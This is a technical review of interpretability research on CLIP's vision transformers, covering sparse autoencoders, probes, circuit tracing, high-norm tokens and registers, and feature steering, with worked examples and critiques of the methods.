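*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many dead features to the TopK rule, under which a feature that never gets into the top K stays unused. The paper replaces the rule with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero. Sparsemax chooses the threshold so that the remaining values add up to 1. Scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.6 and activations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Scores of 3, 1 and 0.1 give a threshold of 2 and leave only the first feature active. The number of active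 features therefore adapts to each state, with no K or λ to set. Because the activations always add up to 1, they show proportions and no longer show how strongly a concept is present.

Wang and colleagues tested the sparsemax method on CLIP's ViT-B/16, at the same layer as PatchSAE, and found more features in use and clearer reference images. Their detailed reconstruction figures are for the language model GPT-2. With 3,072 features, sparsemax had a normalised error of 0.005 on web text, against 0.014 for TopK and BatchTopK. With 6,144 features, the error rose to 0.038 for sparsemax and about 0.06 for the other two, although a larger dictionary should make reconstruction easier. Sparsemax had the lowest error at every size, but such jumps suggest the training was not fully stable.

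## Which concepts appear at which layer

The contents of the residual stream change with depth. To follow a concept through the layers, researchers mainly use linear probes, automatic labels for single units, and estimates of how features at one layer affect features at the next.

### What probes, labels and tracing can establish

A linear probe for a property such as colour learns a weight vector w and a constant b for each possible value c. For a state x, it predicts the value with the highest

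w_c · x + b_c

Training a linear probe at each layer shows where a property becomes easy to read, but not which block added it or whether CLIP uses it. Low accuracy may mean that the property is absent or that it is encoded non-linearly.

A probe can also score well without detecting the concept it was trained on. In PUG:SPAR, a dataset of computer-generated animals, blue objects are on the left and red ones on the right, so a probe trained on colour could learn position instead. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) introduces a version called PUG:SPARE, in which colour and position vary independently.

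Automatic labelling starts with a unit rather than a property, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. However, a label doesn't show how the unit affects later layers. Tracing measures that effect, though only approximately, and people still have to name the features.

### Colours before objects

*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of the order in which concepts appear across layers. The researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a single neuron. In a ViT-B/32, the resulting images showed edges and textures for early layers, parts of objects for deeper ones, and whole objects for the deepest. Some neurons in a CLIP model responded to more abstract concepts. One responded to many different scenes related to music, and another to images related to death.

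In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) counted such concepts in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers and a residual stream width of 768. One was CLIP, one was trained on labelled images, and two, DINOv2 and MAE, were trained on images alone. For each layer, the researchers labelled the 768 numbers that the MLP block outputs. The paper calls these numbers neurons, but they are entries of the vector that the block adds to the stream, not the block's hidden units.

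The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, ran 113,305 images through each model and compared each unit's top images with 20,000 common English words. In simplified form, the score of a word c is

log p(c | top images) − λ log p(c)

The second term lowers the score of words that fit most images. Dorszewski and colleagues kept a label only if its score was above the average for its layer, which left about 309 of the 768 units per layer in CLIP with a label.

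In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, while objects and natural elements such as animals and plants dominated the later ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, about half as many as the late ones, because many early units shared a label. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the model trained on labelled images were labelled "green".

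In most layers, CLIP had the highest share of objects and machines of any model compared. About a quarter of its labelled units in late layers stood for activities, a category that includes golf, fishing and cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest this is because captions often mention activities. When they retrained CLIP to distinguish 200 bird species, the share of natural elements in its late layers rose sharply.

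The trend is more reliable than the exact shares. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP's joint space to match images with words, so it can only assign labels that CLIP connects with the right pictures. The categories also omit shapes, positions and numbers. Single-word labels suit units with one meaning, but *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the coordinates of CLIP's final image vector are highly polysemantic. A check that doesn't rely on words still supports the trend. A separate model that rates how complex an image looks gave higher ratings to the top images of later layers, in CLIP as well.

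People can describe features that a word list leaves out. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and two other vision transformers, and annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. Across the layers, CLIP's features progressed from colours and lines to objects, in much the same order as the other models' features.

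To interpret features in early layers, the annotators had to look at the patch where a feature was most active, because the whole image often revealed little. One early feature of the supervised model responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly within the patch grid. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late ones. Some represented the space between two objects or vanishing points, which few lists of common words would include.

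The SAEs also needed more active features or larger dictionaries to reconstruct deeper layers equally well, except for the last two. This result fits the growing number of different labels that Dorszewski and colleagues found, and it doesn't depend on how the features are labeled.

### Tracing a tennis ball through CLIP

An order of appearance doesn't prove that early features help to produce late ones. The residual replacement model tests this by treating the network as a graph. Its nodes are SAE features, plus one node per layer for the reconstruction error, and its edges connect features at neighbouring layers. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the importance of the edge is

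I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the median activation of the earlier feature over the dataset, and m is the target class's score minus the average score of all classes. Suppose u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.4 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to m. The path from u through d then adds 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 to m.

To find a circuit, the researchers select the features in the last layer that matter most for the class. They then select the features in the previous layer with the largest total importance for those already chosen, and repeat this back to the first layer. The table gives the main steps for a picture of a tennis ball in CLIP's ViT-B/16, with layers numbered from 0.

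| Layer | Feature | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 214 and 17 | Background of the ball |
| 2 and 3 | 41 and 838 | Texture of the ball |
| 4 | 703 | Edges on both sides |
| 4 | 1406 | Lower edge |
| 5 | 540 | Round object |
| 6 | 0 | Several round objects |
| 7 and 8 | 139 and 274 | Ball |
| 9 | 957 | The stripes of a tennis ball |

The features up to layer 6 would fit many other round objects, and only the stripes at layer 9 distinguish a tennis ball from them. Classes can also share features. Feature 518 of layer 7, which responds to devices with buttons, appears in CLIP's circuits for both a mobile phone and an oscilloscope.

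Replacing the class score m with the activation of a chosen feature gives a circuit for that feature. In CLIP, lines at different angles combine into a curve detector at layer 3. The supervised ViT has a similar circuit, in which colour contrasts at layer 0 lead to lines at layer 1 and curves at layers 2 and 3. In tests with artificial curves, each of the supervised model's curve detectors responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles.

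Position features also change across layers. At layer 3 of CLIP, one feature responds to the bottom of the image and another to objects, and both contribute to a layer-4 feature for background at the bottom. In the supervised ViT, early position features cover single patches, rows or columns, while later ones are more diffuse.

An edge in a circuit can show the stream carrying a feature forward rather than a new computation. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the direction most similar to a given feature in the next layer always belonged to the circuit too. At other steps, features combine. For example, two layer-3 features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a layer-4 feature, and their combination reached 0.62.

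### How well the circuits account for predictions

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score a circuit C preserves:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full graph and ∅ the empty circuit. A second test removes the circuit and measures how much of the score disappears. A third ablates the circuit's features at one layer and measures how much its later features weaken. The table shows the results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 in percent. "Corrected" refers to a method that reduces noise in the gradients.

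| Nodes | Faithfulness | Score lost on removal | Weakening of later features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 27.0 | 84.4 | 31.1 |
| Selected SAE features, ordinary gradients | 52.2 | 99.2 | 43.0 |
| Selected SAE features, corrected gradients | 82.3 | 99.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected raw units, corrected gradients | 32.4 | 95.4 | |

Faithfulness distinguishes the methods best. Removal is a weak test because even random circuits score 84.4% on it. CLIP's circuits depended heavily on the gradient correction and were less faithful than those of the supervised ViT (94.1%) and DINOv2 (85.1%).

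All these figures summarise circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so the faithfulness of a small circuit, such as the one for the tennis ball, may be much lower than 82.3%. The method also averages each feature over all tokens and skips the attention blocks, so it can link a round shape at layer 5 to a ball at layer 7, but it can't show which attention head moved the information or between which patches.

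### How early features reach the image vector

The tennis-ball circuit in ViT-B/16 contains a "ball" feature by layer 7, yet in the OpenCLIP models the last four layers directly contribute most of the image vector. Both can be true because circuit edges measure a feature's influence through later blocks, which a layer's direct contribution excludes.

The findings also concern different tokens, since a feature's average over all tokens mostly reflects the patch tokens, while direct effects include only what reaches the class token. Early and middle layers can therefore build up a description of the ball in the patch tokens, which late heads then copy to the class token. This is consistent with ViT-B/32, where neurons in layers 8 to 10 have a large effect through later heads.

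Ghiasi and colleagues tested how much the class token depends on the earlier layers in a ViT-B/16 trained for classification. They kept it apart from the patches in the first 11 layers and inserted it at layer 12 with the same value for every image. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%. The patches therefore held most of the information needed for classification before the last layer, although the loss of 5.6 points suggests that earlier exchanges with the class token also help. The same experiment in CLIP would show whether its class token depends as little on the earlier layers.

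### Whether to read from the last layer

If late layers convert information into the form that the image vector needs, they may also discard information that other tasks need. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a contrastive model with two billion parameters. The model's intermediate layers could rival AIMv2, a model trained to write captions, on language tasks, and DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as estimating depth. The best layer for these tasks came before the output and differed from task to task.

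Bolya and colleagues then trained the model further to bring these features to its last layer. For language tasks, they trained it together with a language model. For spatial tasks, they used the model's own intermediate features as targets and added guidance from SAM 2, a segmentation model. The spatial version scored 66.0 on COCO's standard measure of object detection, a record at the time. The output can hold these features after further training, so their earlier weakness there came from the original training, not the architecture.

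A plausible explanation is that the contrastive loss depends on captions, which rarely give each object's distance or exact outline. Identifying what the image shows may still require this information in intermediate layers.

These results may not carry over fully to OpenAI's CLIP, because Perception Encoder also learned from videos and its training differed from CLIP's in image resolution, batch size, position encoding and the way it pools tokens into one vector. Bolya and colleagues credit their improved image training for the strength of the intermediate features. For a given CLIP model and concept, it is safest to train probes at several layers and choose between them using held-out images. The last layer remains the natural choice for comparing images with text. The best layer for suppressing a concept may differ from both.

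### The number three in different kinds of images

A probe can work even if the model represents one concept in several unrelated ways. Suppose the change from two to three shifts the image vector by (1, 0) for photos of fingers and by (0, 1) for written digits. If every "two" is at (0, 0), a probe that adds the two coordinates and checks whether the sum exceeds 0.5 classifies all the images correctly. But the two shifts are at right angles, so a direction learned from fingers would be useless for digits.

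In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for shared directions in the final-layer vectors of 46 vision encoders. For each kind of image, they paired "twos" with the most similar "threes" and subtracted one vector from the other. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference for the same or another kind of image. For comparisons within the same kind, they left the tested pair out of the average. The table shows the results for a CLIP model from OpenCLIP.

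| Direction from | Dots | Fingers | Written digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Written digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

In CLIP, all 12 values for pairs of different kinds were significantly higher than for random pairs of images. In a supervised ViT, only 4 of the 12 were, and none exceeded 0.05. The change from clean to dirty was tested on carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms, and 11 of 12 comparisons passed in CLIP, compared with 1 of 12 in the supervised model.

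CLIP therefore represents "three" partly in the same way across these images, but the shared part is small, since similarities between different kinds of images are far below those within one kind. Some of the overlap could come from simple visual cues, because three dots and three spheres both cover more of the picture than two. That is less likely for digits and fingers, since a written 3 doesn't contain more objects than a written 2. Captions might explain that link, because they use the same word for the digit and the number of fingers. The counting head in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, whose descriptions include both numerals and numbers of people, is also consistent with a partly shared direction.

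Sonthalia and colleagues also used the direction from one kind of image to classify images of another kind. For the concepts "two" and "three", accuracy tended to be higher in models whose directions agreed more closely. A probe trained on one kind of image may therefore transfer to others, but researchers need to test this for each concept and model.

### Which colour belongs to which object

Attribute binding means representing which property belongs to which object. An image of an orange square and a blue triangle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and an orange triangle. Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped, a test on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. CLIP scored 56% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

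Linear probes trained on the image vectors alone reached 96% accuracy on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE. Each probe predicted the attribute of one object, such as the colour of the cube, from eight options. The training and test sets shared no combination of attribute and object, so the probes couldn't rely on combinations they had seen in training.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 12%, but that is too low a standard for binding, because a probe could guess the right colour about half the time from a vector that listed only the two colours in the scene. A more useful control is an encoder they trained to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. A probe on that encoder's image vectors reached 66%. CLIP's 96% is well above that, so its image vector contains information about binding.

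The text vectors contain it too, as probes on them reached 100% on both datasets. A simple example shows how matching can still fail. Suppose the first coordinate records which colours and shapes are present. Images record the binding in the second coordinate and texts in the third:

| | Correct pairing | Swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Text vector | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

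The dot product of either image with either text is 1, so it gives no information about binding. Moving the third coordinate of the texts to the second gives a dot product of 2 for the right caption and 0 for the wrong one.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear map on CLIP's text vectors based on this principle, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers and leaving both encoders unchanged. With the map, CLIP chose the right caption more often on several datasets of real photographs, so the problem is at least partly in how the image and text vectors align. Because the map changes how CLIP compares images with text, this result doesn't show that the original model uses the binding information.

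These probes read only the final vectors, so the layer at which CLIP links a colour to its object is still unknown. Finding it would require probing the residual stream itself. Methods that name directions by their closest texts, such as TEXTSPAN, could miss binding for the same reason caption matching does.

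## What the class token, patch tokens and high-norm tokens carry

The residual stream holds a separate vector for every token, so a concept can be located by its position in the image grid as well as by layer. Most patch tokens in CLIP seem to represent roughly what their own square of the image shows, but a few have unusually long vectors and seem to carry information about the whole image.

### Active features per token

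Joseph and colleagues counted how many SAE features were active on each token of ViT-B/32. Patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features, with higher counts near the centre of the image, and this central bias lasted up to the final layer. The bias may come from the photographs, since people tend to put the main object in the middle. The class token had few active features in early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7. It starts with the same value for every image, so it holds little information about the image until attention brings some in from the patches.

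These counts depend heavily on the SAE's sparsity setting, as the paper's appendix shows for SAEs trained on the output of MLP blocks. The table gives the results for layer 5, counting from 0.

| Penalty weight λ | Active features, average over all tokens | Active features, class token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 368 | 31 | 76.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 930 | 93 | 88.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,841 | 1,285 | 98.3% |

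With the strongest penalty, an average token has about 12 times as many active features as the class token. With the weakest, it has only 1.4 times as many, so the ratio depends partly on the penalty. The same caution applies to Joseph and colleagues' comparison with the language model GPT-2, whose tokens had 20 to 50 active features in SAEs that someone else had trained. A TopK SAE can't show such differences because it gives every token the same number of active features.

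*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) compares the content of patch tokens with that of the class token, using 576 patch tokens per image from ViT-L/14 and a dataset in which a phrase refers to one object in the picture. Patches on that object were only weakly similar to the class token, and even less similar to the text encoder's output for the phrase. The paper attributes this to patches on the object receiving a weaker training signal from the contrastive loss and keeping more local detail. Looking for the patches most similar to a caption is therefore an unreliable way to find the object it describes.

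### The discovery of high-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated bright spots that appeared in attention maps over empty parts of images. In DINOv2, the spots coincided with patch tokens whose norm, or vector length, was about ten times the usual value. In the largest version of the model, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 and tended to occur where a patch looked almost the same as its neighbours, as in a plain background.

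Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. Some probes predicted the token's position in the grid or the pixels of its patch. Others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

| Token | Position (% correct) | Pixel error | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 18.38 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
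| High-norm patch | 22.8 | 25.23 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Class token | | | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

High-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch, but they were far better than ordinary patch tokens for identifying aircraft and car models. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

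They tested this by training models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't start from any part of the image and that the encoder discards at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, adding four registers barely changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 59.9% to 60.1%. A depth probe became more accurate, but a method for finding objects without labels did slightly worse.

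The probes in the table are on DINOv2, so they don't establish what high-norm tokens contain in CLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated parts of Darcet and colleagues' study on more models and found that some of its claims do not generalise. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the larger versions of DINOv2, but in the newer study OpenCLIP's base model had as many as its much larger "huge" model, or more. The newer study also found patches in one DINOv2 model that attracted strong attention without having a high norm, so researchers should measure the norm directly instead of inferring it from an attention map.

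### How a few neurons create them

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the MLP block of layer 6, counting from 0. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norm jumped after that block, and the class token's attention to the high-norm patches rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in the block were consistently very active on the patch with the highest norm. Their activation maps matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens, not just that one.

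Some neurons in earlier layers showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues selected the ten neurons in layers 0 to 5 with the highest average activation on patches that later had a norm above 75, and called them register neurons. To test whether these neurons cause the high norms, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set its activation on all other patches to zero. For example, if a neuron's activations on four patches are 0, 9, 1 and 0, choosing the last patch changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 9.

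The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect, even with the register neurons' high activations copied into them, so the register neurons' output weights must matter too. Several register neurons in layer 5 have large output weights for the same stream coordinates, such as 408 and 579, which is an exception to the rule that single coordinates have no special role.

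The same edit can move the high norms out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added an empty token to the input and copied the register neurons' activations there. This "test-time register" requires no training. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. When they instead set the register neurons to zero, accuracy in ViT-B/16 fell by about 20%. The model evidently depends on a high-norm token somewhere, but the token's position matters little.

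It is less clear why the model needs the token. In a DINOv2 model, a probe on the test-time register classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for one on a central patch, so the register contains information about the whole image. But later layers may not use that information. Jiang and colleagues report that the token can be replaced by an attention bias, a term that changes the attention computation directly. They also suggest that the main role of trained registers may be to hold large activations. In that case, the information that probes find could be a by-product of the token exchanging information with other tokens.

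Some evidence from OpenAI's CLIP suggests that high-norm tokens lose their local content. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto patches with written words, the words caused far fewer model errors. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes the remaining content as smooth, scene-level information that differs from what the class token and the patches carry.

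### Shifting an image by one patch

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) used SAEs to separate features tied to a particular patch from those that depend on the wider image. They enlarged a picture to be one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then took one input-sized crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. For ViT-L/14, the enlarged picture is 238 by 238 pixels and each crop is 224 by 224, so the crops share a 15 by 15 grid of patches with identical pixels. Only the position vectors of these patches and a narrow strip of the image around them differ between the two crops.

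A tiny shift of the image can change which patches become high-norm tokens, which suggests that a token's high norm doesn't depend only on its own pixels. Ro and colleagues compared the class token's attention to high-norm patches in the two crops using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the weight in one map must move to match the other. In ViT-L/14, this distance was 4.4 patches for high-norm tokens and 1.3 for the rest. Part of the gap may arise because there are so few high-norm tokens that a change in the position of one moves a large share of the weight. A comparison with equally small sets of ordinary patches would show how much of the gap this explains.

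They then applied the same idea to single features. For each of the three CLIP models they studied, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on patch tokens from the last layer, with an average of 30 active features per token. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most, made the two crops, and recorded the feature's activation on every shared patch. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) of feature j is

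CDSⱼ = (1/5) Σₘ EMD(Mₘ,₁, Mₘ,₂) / D

where Mₘ,₁ and Mₘ,₂ are the activation maps for the two crops of image m, scaled so that each adds up to 1. EMD is the earth mover's distance, and D is the diagonal of the shared grid, which makes models with different grids comparable.

In ViT-L/14, D is 15 × √2 ≈ 21.2 patches. A feature that is active on the same single patch in both crops scores 0. If its activation moves three patches right and four down, the distance is 5 and the score for that image is 5 / 21.2 = 0.24. If half the activation stays in place and the other half moves this way, the score is 0.12.

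Most features had low scores, but the histograms also had separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues chose a threshold for each model to separate the main peak from the others. They treated features at or below the threshold as local and those above it as global. The third column gives the thresholds in patches.

| Model | Threshold | Distance in patches | Local features | Global features |
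|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 17,329 | 7,247 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 27,887 | 4,881 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 | 22,323 | 10,445 |

The thresholds come from the shape of each histogram, so a feature with a score of 0.17 would count as global in ViT-B/16 but local in ViT-L/14. This makes the share of global features, which ranges from 15% to 32%, hard to compare between models.

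In ViT-B/16, the global group's average activation was 1.66 on ordinary tokens and 83.45 on high-norm tokens, while the local group's was 31.51 and 10.39. This connects the global features to high-norm tokens, but the score measures instability, not how much of the image a feature describes. A feature for night scenes that was equally active on every patch would score 0 and count as local, even though it describes the whole image.

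### Removing local or global features

Ro and colleagues compared what the two groups contain by subtracting one group's part of the SAE reconstruction from the patch tokens and training linear probes on the result. The ImageNet probe received the average of all patch tokens. ADE20K tests how well a probe assigns each pixel to a category, and NYUd measures a probe's error in estimating depth.

| Model | Features removed | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | NYUd (error) |
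|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.8841 |
| ViT-B/16 | Local | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.9481 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.8616 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.8029 |
| ViT-L/14 | Local | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.8878 |
| ViT-L/14 | Global | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.7994 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.8063 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.8825 |
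| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Global | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.7894 |

Removing local features cut ViT-B/16's segmentation score by more than half, while removing global features hardly changed it. The same contrast appeared in DINOv2 and two other vision transformers. However, the local group is larger and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing it takes away much more of each patch vector. Removing random features with the same total activation as the local group would show how much of the loss is specific to local features.

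Removing global features raised ImageNet accuracy slightly in all three models. That consistency matters because Ro and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so the 0.72-point gain for ViT-B/16 would be weak evidence by itself. They suggest that the remaining vectors are easier for a linear classifier to use. A few very long vectors may also distort the average over patches.

The 336-pixel model, however, became more accurate on ImageNet without the local features, rising from 80.69% to 82.89%. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features become more useful for classification as models or input resolutions grow. This fits their finding that ViT-L/14 lost less accuracy than ViT-B/16, as well as their tests on larger versions of other vision transformers.

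But the split is also less clean in the 336-pixel model, where local features were more active on high-norm tokens (89.31) than on ordinary ones (50.89), and many background patches had raised norms. Ro and colleagues think the model has learned local features for backgrounds, which its high-norm tokens share. If so, removing the local group would also remove a lot of background information, which could improve classification even if global features had not become more useful. Repeating the test with several thresholds, or removing only the background features, could separate the two explanations.

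None of these tests shows what CLIP itself relies on, because its image vector doesn't depend on the last-layer patch tokens that Ro and colleagues edited. Removing the global features at an earlier layer would test whether CLIP uses them.

### Consequences for heatmaps and patch-level edits

A patch token does not necessarily carry information about its own part of the image. Attention heatmaps are especially likely to mislead, because the class token attends strongly to high-norm patches. *Bifocal* (2026) addresses this by fitting a line that predicts a patch's attention from its norm, then ranking patches by how far they lie above the line. Test-time registers also help, raising the mIoU of OpenCLIP's last-layer attention maps on ImageNet-segmentation from 34.7 to 40.0, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

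High-norm patches may distort heatmaps of patch contributions less, like those of Gandelsman and colleagues, because these heatmaps depend on the content a head takes from each patch as well as on the attention weights. Darcet and colleagues saw the high-norm spots in the vectors that OpenCLIP uses to compute attention weights, but not in the value vectors, which contain the content that attention passes on. A high-norm patch can therefore receive a lot of attention and still add little to the image vector.

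SAE activation maps, including PatchSAE's, need a separate check because high-norm tokens often form in uniform areas, like the patch of floor that misleadingly activated the "Despair" feature of Han and colleagues. A quick test is to shift the image by one patch. If the bright spot stays on the same object, the feature is probably tied to that object. If it jumps elsewhere, the map doesn't reliably show what the feature responds to.

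*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes a feature on the patches where it is most active, then uses a decoder to turn the edited patch tokens back into an image so that people can see what the feature represents. For a global feature, these patches may be high-norm tokens in the background, in which case the edit would miss the object. For features of the class token, the paper instead traces the activation back to the patch tokens and edits the patch features that contribute most.

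Editing only the patches that show an object can also leave information about it in other tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens have already formed by the time of an edit after layer 6. They may have absorbed information about the object, which later attention heads can still read. Editing before that layer, or editing all tokens, would reduce this risk.

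## Changing CLIP's classifications by suppressing or amplifying concepts

Researchers test whether CLIP's classification of an image depends on a concept, such as blond hair or water, by changing the activation that encodes the concept and comparing the classifications before and after.

### Four edits and what they leave in place

Most studies use one of four edits. In the table, x is a token's residual stream state, d is a direction of length 1, and fⱼ is the activation of SAE feature j, whose direction is dⱼ. The edit in the last row changes the final image vector z. In that row, c is one head's contribution to z for this image, and c̄ is that head's average contribution over many images.

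| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction with strength α | x + α d |
| Setting a feature to the value s | x + (s − fⱼ) dⱼ |
| Zeroing a feature | x − fⱼ dⱼ |
| Mean-ablating a head's direct effect | z − c + c̄ |

Adding a direction moves every state by the same amount, whether or not the concept is already present. Setting a feature to s instead moves each state along dⱼ by the difference between s and the feature's current activation. With s = 5, a state where the activation is 2 moves by 3, and a state where it is already 5 does not move. Zeroing a feature is the case s = 0, so it changes only the tokens on which the feature is active.

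The two SAE formulas hold only if the researcher adds back the reconstruction error ε(x) = x − x̂. Otherwise, the edit also changes images in which feature j is inactive.

Zeroing a feature doesn't remove everything that points in its direction. In the earlier example, "fur" was (1, 0), "grass" was (0.6, 0.8), and a dog on grass had the state 2 × fur + 5 × grass = (5, 4). Zeroing "grass" leaves (2, 0), which still has a dot product of 1.2 with the grass direction, so a later block that reads along this direction receives a weak signal from the "fur" feature. Information about the concept can also remain in related features, in ε(x) and on other tokens.

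Mean-ablating a head's direct effect leaves all other contributions unchanged, including those of other heads that carry the concept. But the three edits to the stream also change the input to every later block.

### Measuring how far one feature can move the answer

Joseph and colleagues proposed a score for how precisely a feature can control CLIP's output. They compared each image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities P that add up to 1. They then set one feature to the value s on every patch and computed the new probabilities P̃. With the sum over words written out, the steerability of the feature is

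S = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢ(v) − Pᵢ(v))²

for N images i and all words v.

Suppose four words start with probabilities near zero, and steering divides the total probability evenly among them. Each word gains 1/4, so the score, which is the sum of the squared gains, is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores 1/10. The score therefore favours features with few target words.

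This measure ignores what the words mean. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores 1/2, and so does one that equally promotes "aircraft" and "aviation". One feature in CLIP spread its probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which most people would regard as one concept. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest a second measure, which multiplies each word's probability by the distance of its text vector from the vocabulary's average and adds up the results. They justify it for the case where the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. But in that case the average lies near the centre, so every word is about 1 away from it and every feature scores about 1. The average similarity between the promoted words would more directly distinguish a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization"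 from one that promotes "aircraft" and "aviation".

The formula also counts probability that words lose. If CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and an edit spreads the probability evenly over the 5,000 words, the loss for "dog" alone contributes about 0.16. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if its score is above 0.10, so a feature could qualify even if editing it only destroys confident predictions. Counting only the words that gain probability would prevent this.

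### What a steering strength of 150 measures

Joseph and colleagues computed the score for 12,000 of the 49,152 features of an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on layer 11 of ViT-B/32. Of these, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100, including one for dragons, moved all the probability to a single word. They used a steering strength of 150 because larger values made no further difference.

The architecture explains why the effect levels off. Layer 11 is the last layer (counting from 0), so only the final normalisation and the projection P follow its output. When s is large, the term s dⱼ dominates the state, and the normalisation removes the state's length, so the result hardly depends on the image. For example, in two dimensions, adding 150 × (1, 0) to the state (3, 4) gives (153, 4), which is less than two degrees away from (1, 0).

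At this layer, then, the score mostly measures whether the feature's direction, once normalised and projected, is close to one word and far from the rest. This helps with naming features and shows which ones could override CLIP's classification. But the score is a poor measure of how much a feature contributes at the activation levels that real photographs produce. Setting each feature to its highest natural activation, or a small multiple of it, would measure that better.

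Joseph and colleagues suggest that the unnatural strength of the intervention may be one reason some features had only a diffuse effect. Another possible reason is that the vocabulary lacks the right word. For one such feature, the most promoted words included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which are clearly related, but none dominated. Extreme strengths are harder to interpret at earlier layers, because the remaining attention and MLP blocks have to process states unlike any they received in training.

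### Features compared with stream coordinates

SAE features seem to offer far more control than the model's original units. Joseph and colleagues sampled 25% of each at layer 11 and could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%) with features, but only about 50 (1%) with what they call neurons. They don't define "neurons" for this experiment, but the comparison's caption refers to the residual stream, so they very probably mean the stream's 768 coordinates rather than hidden units of an MLP block.

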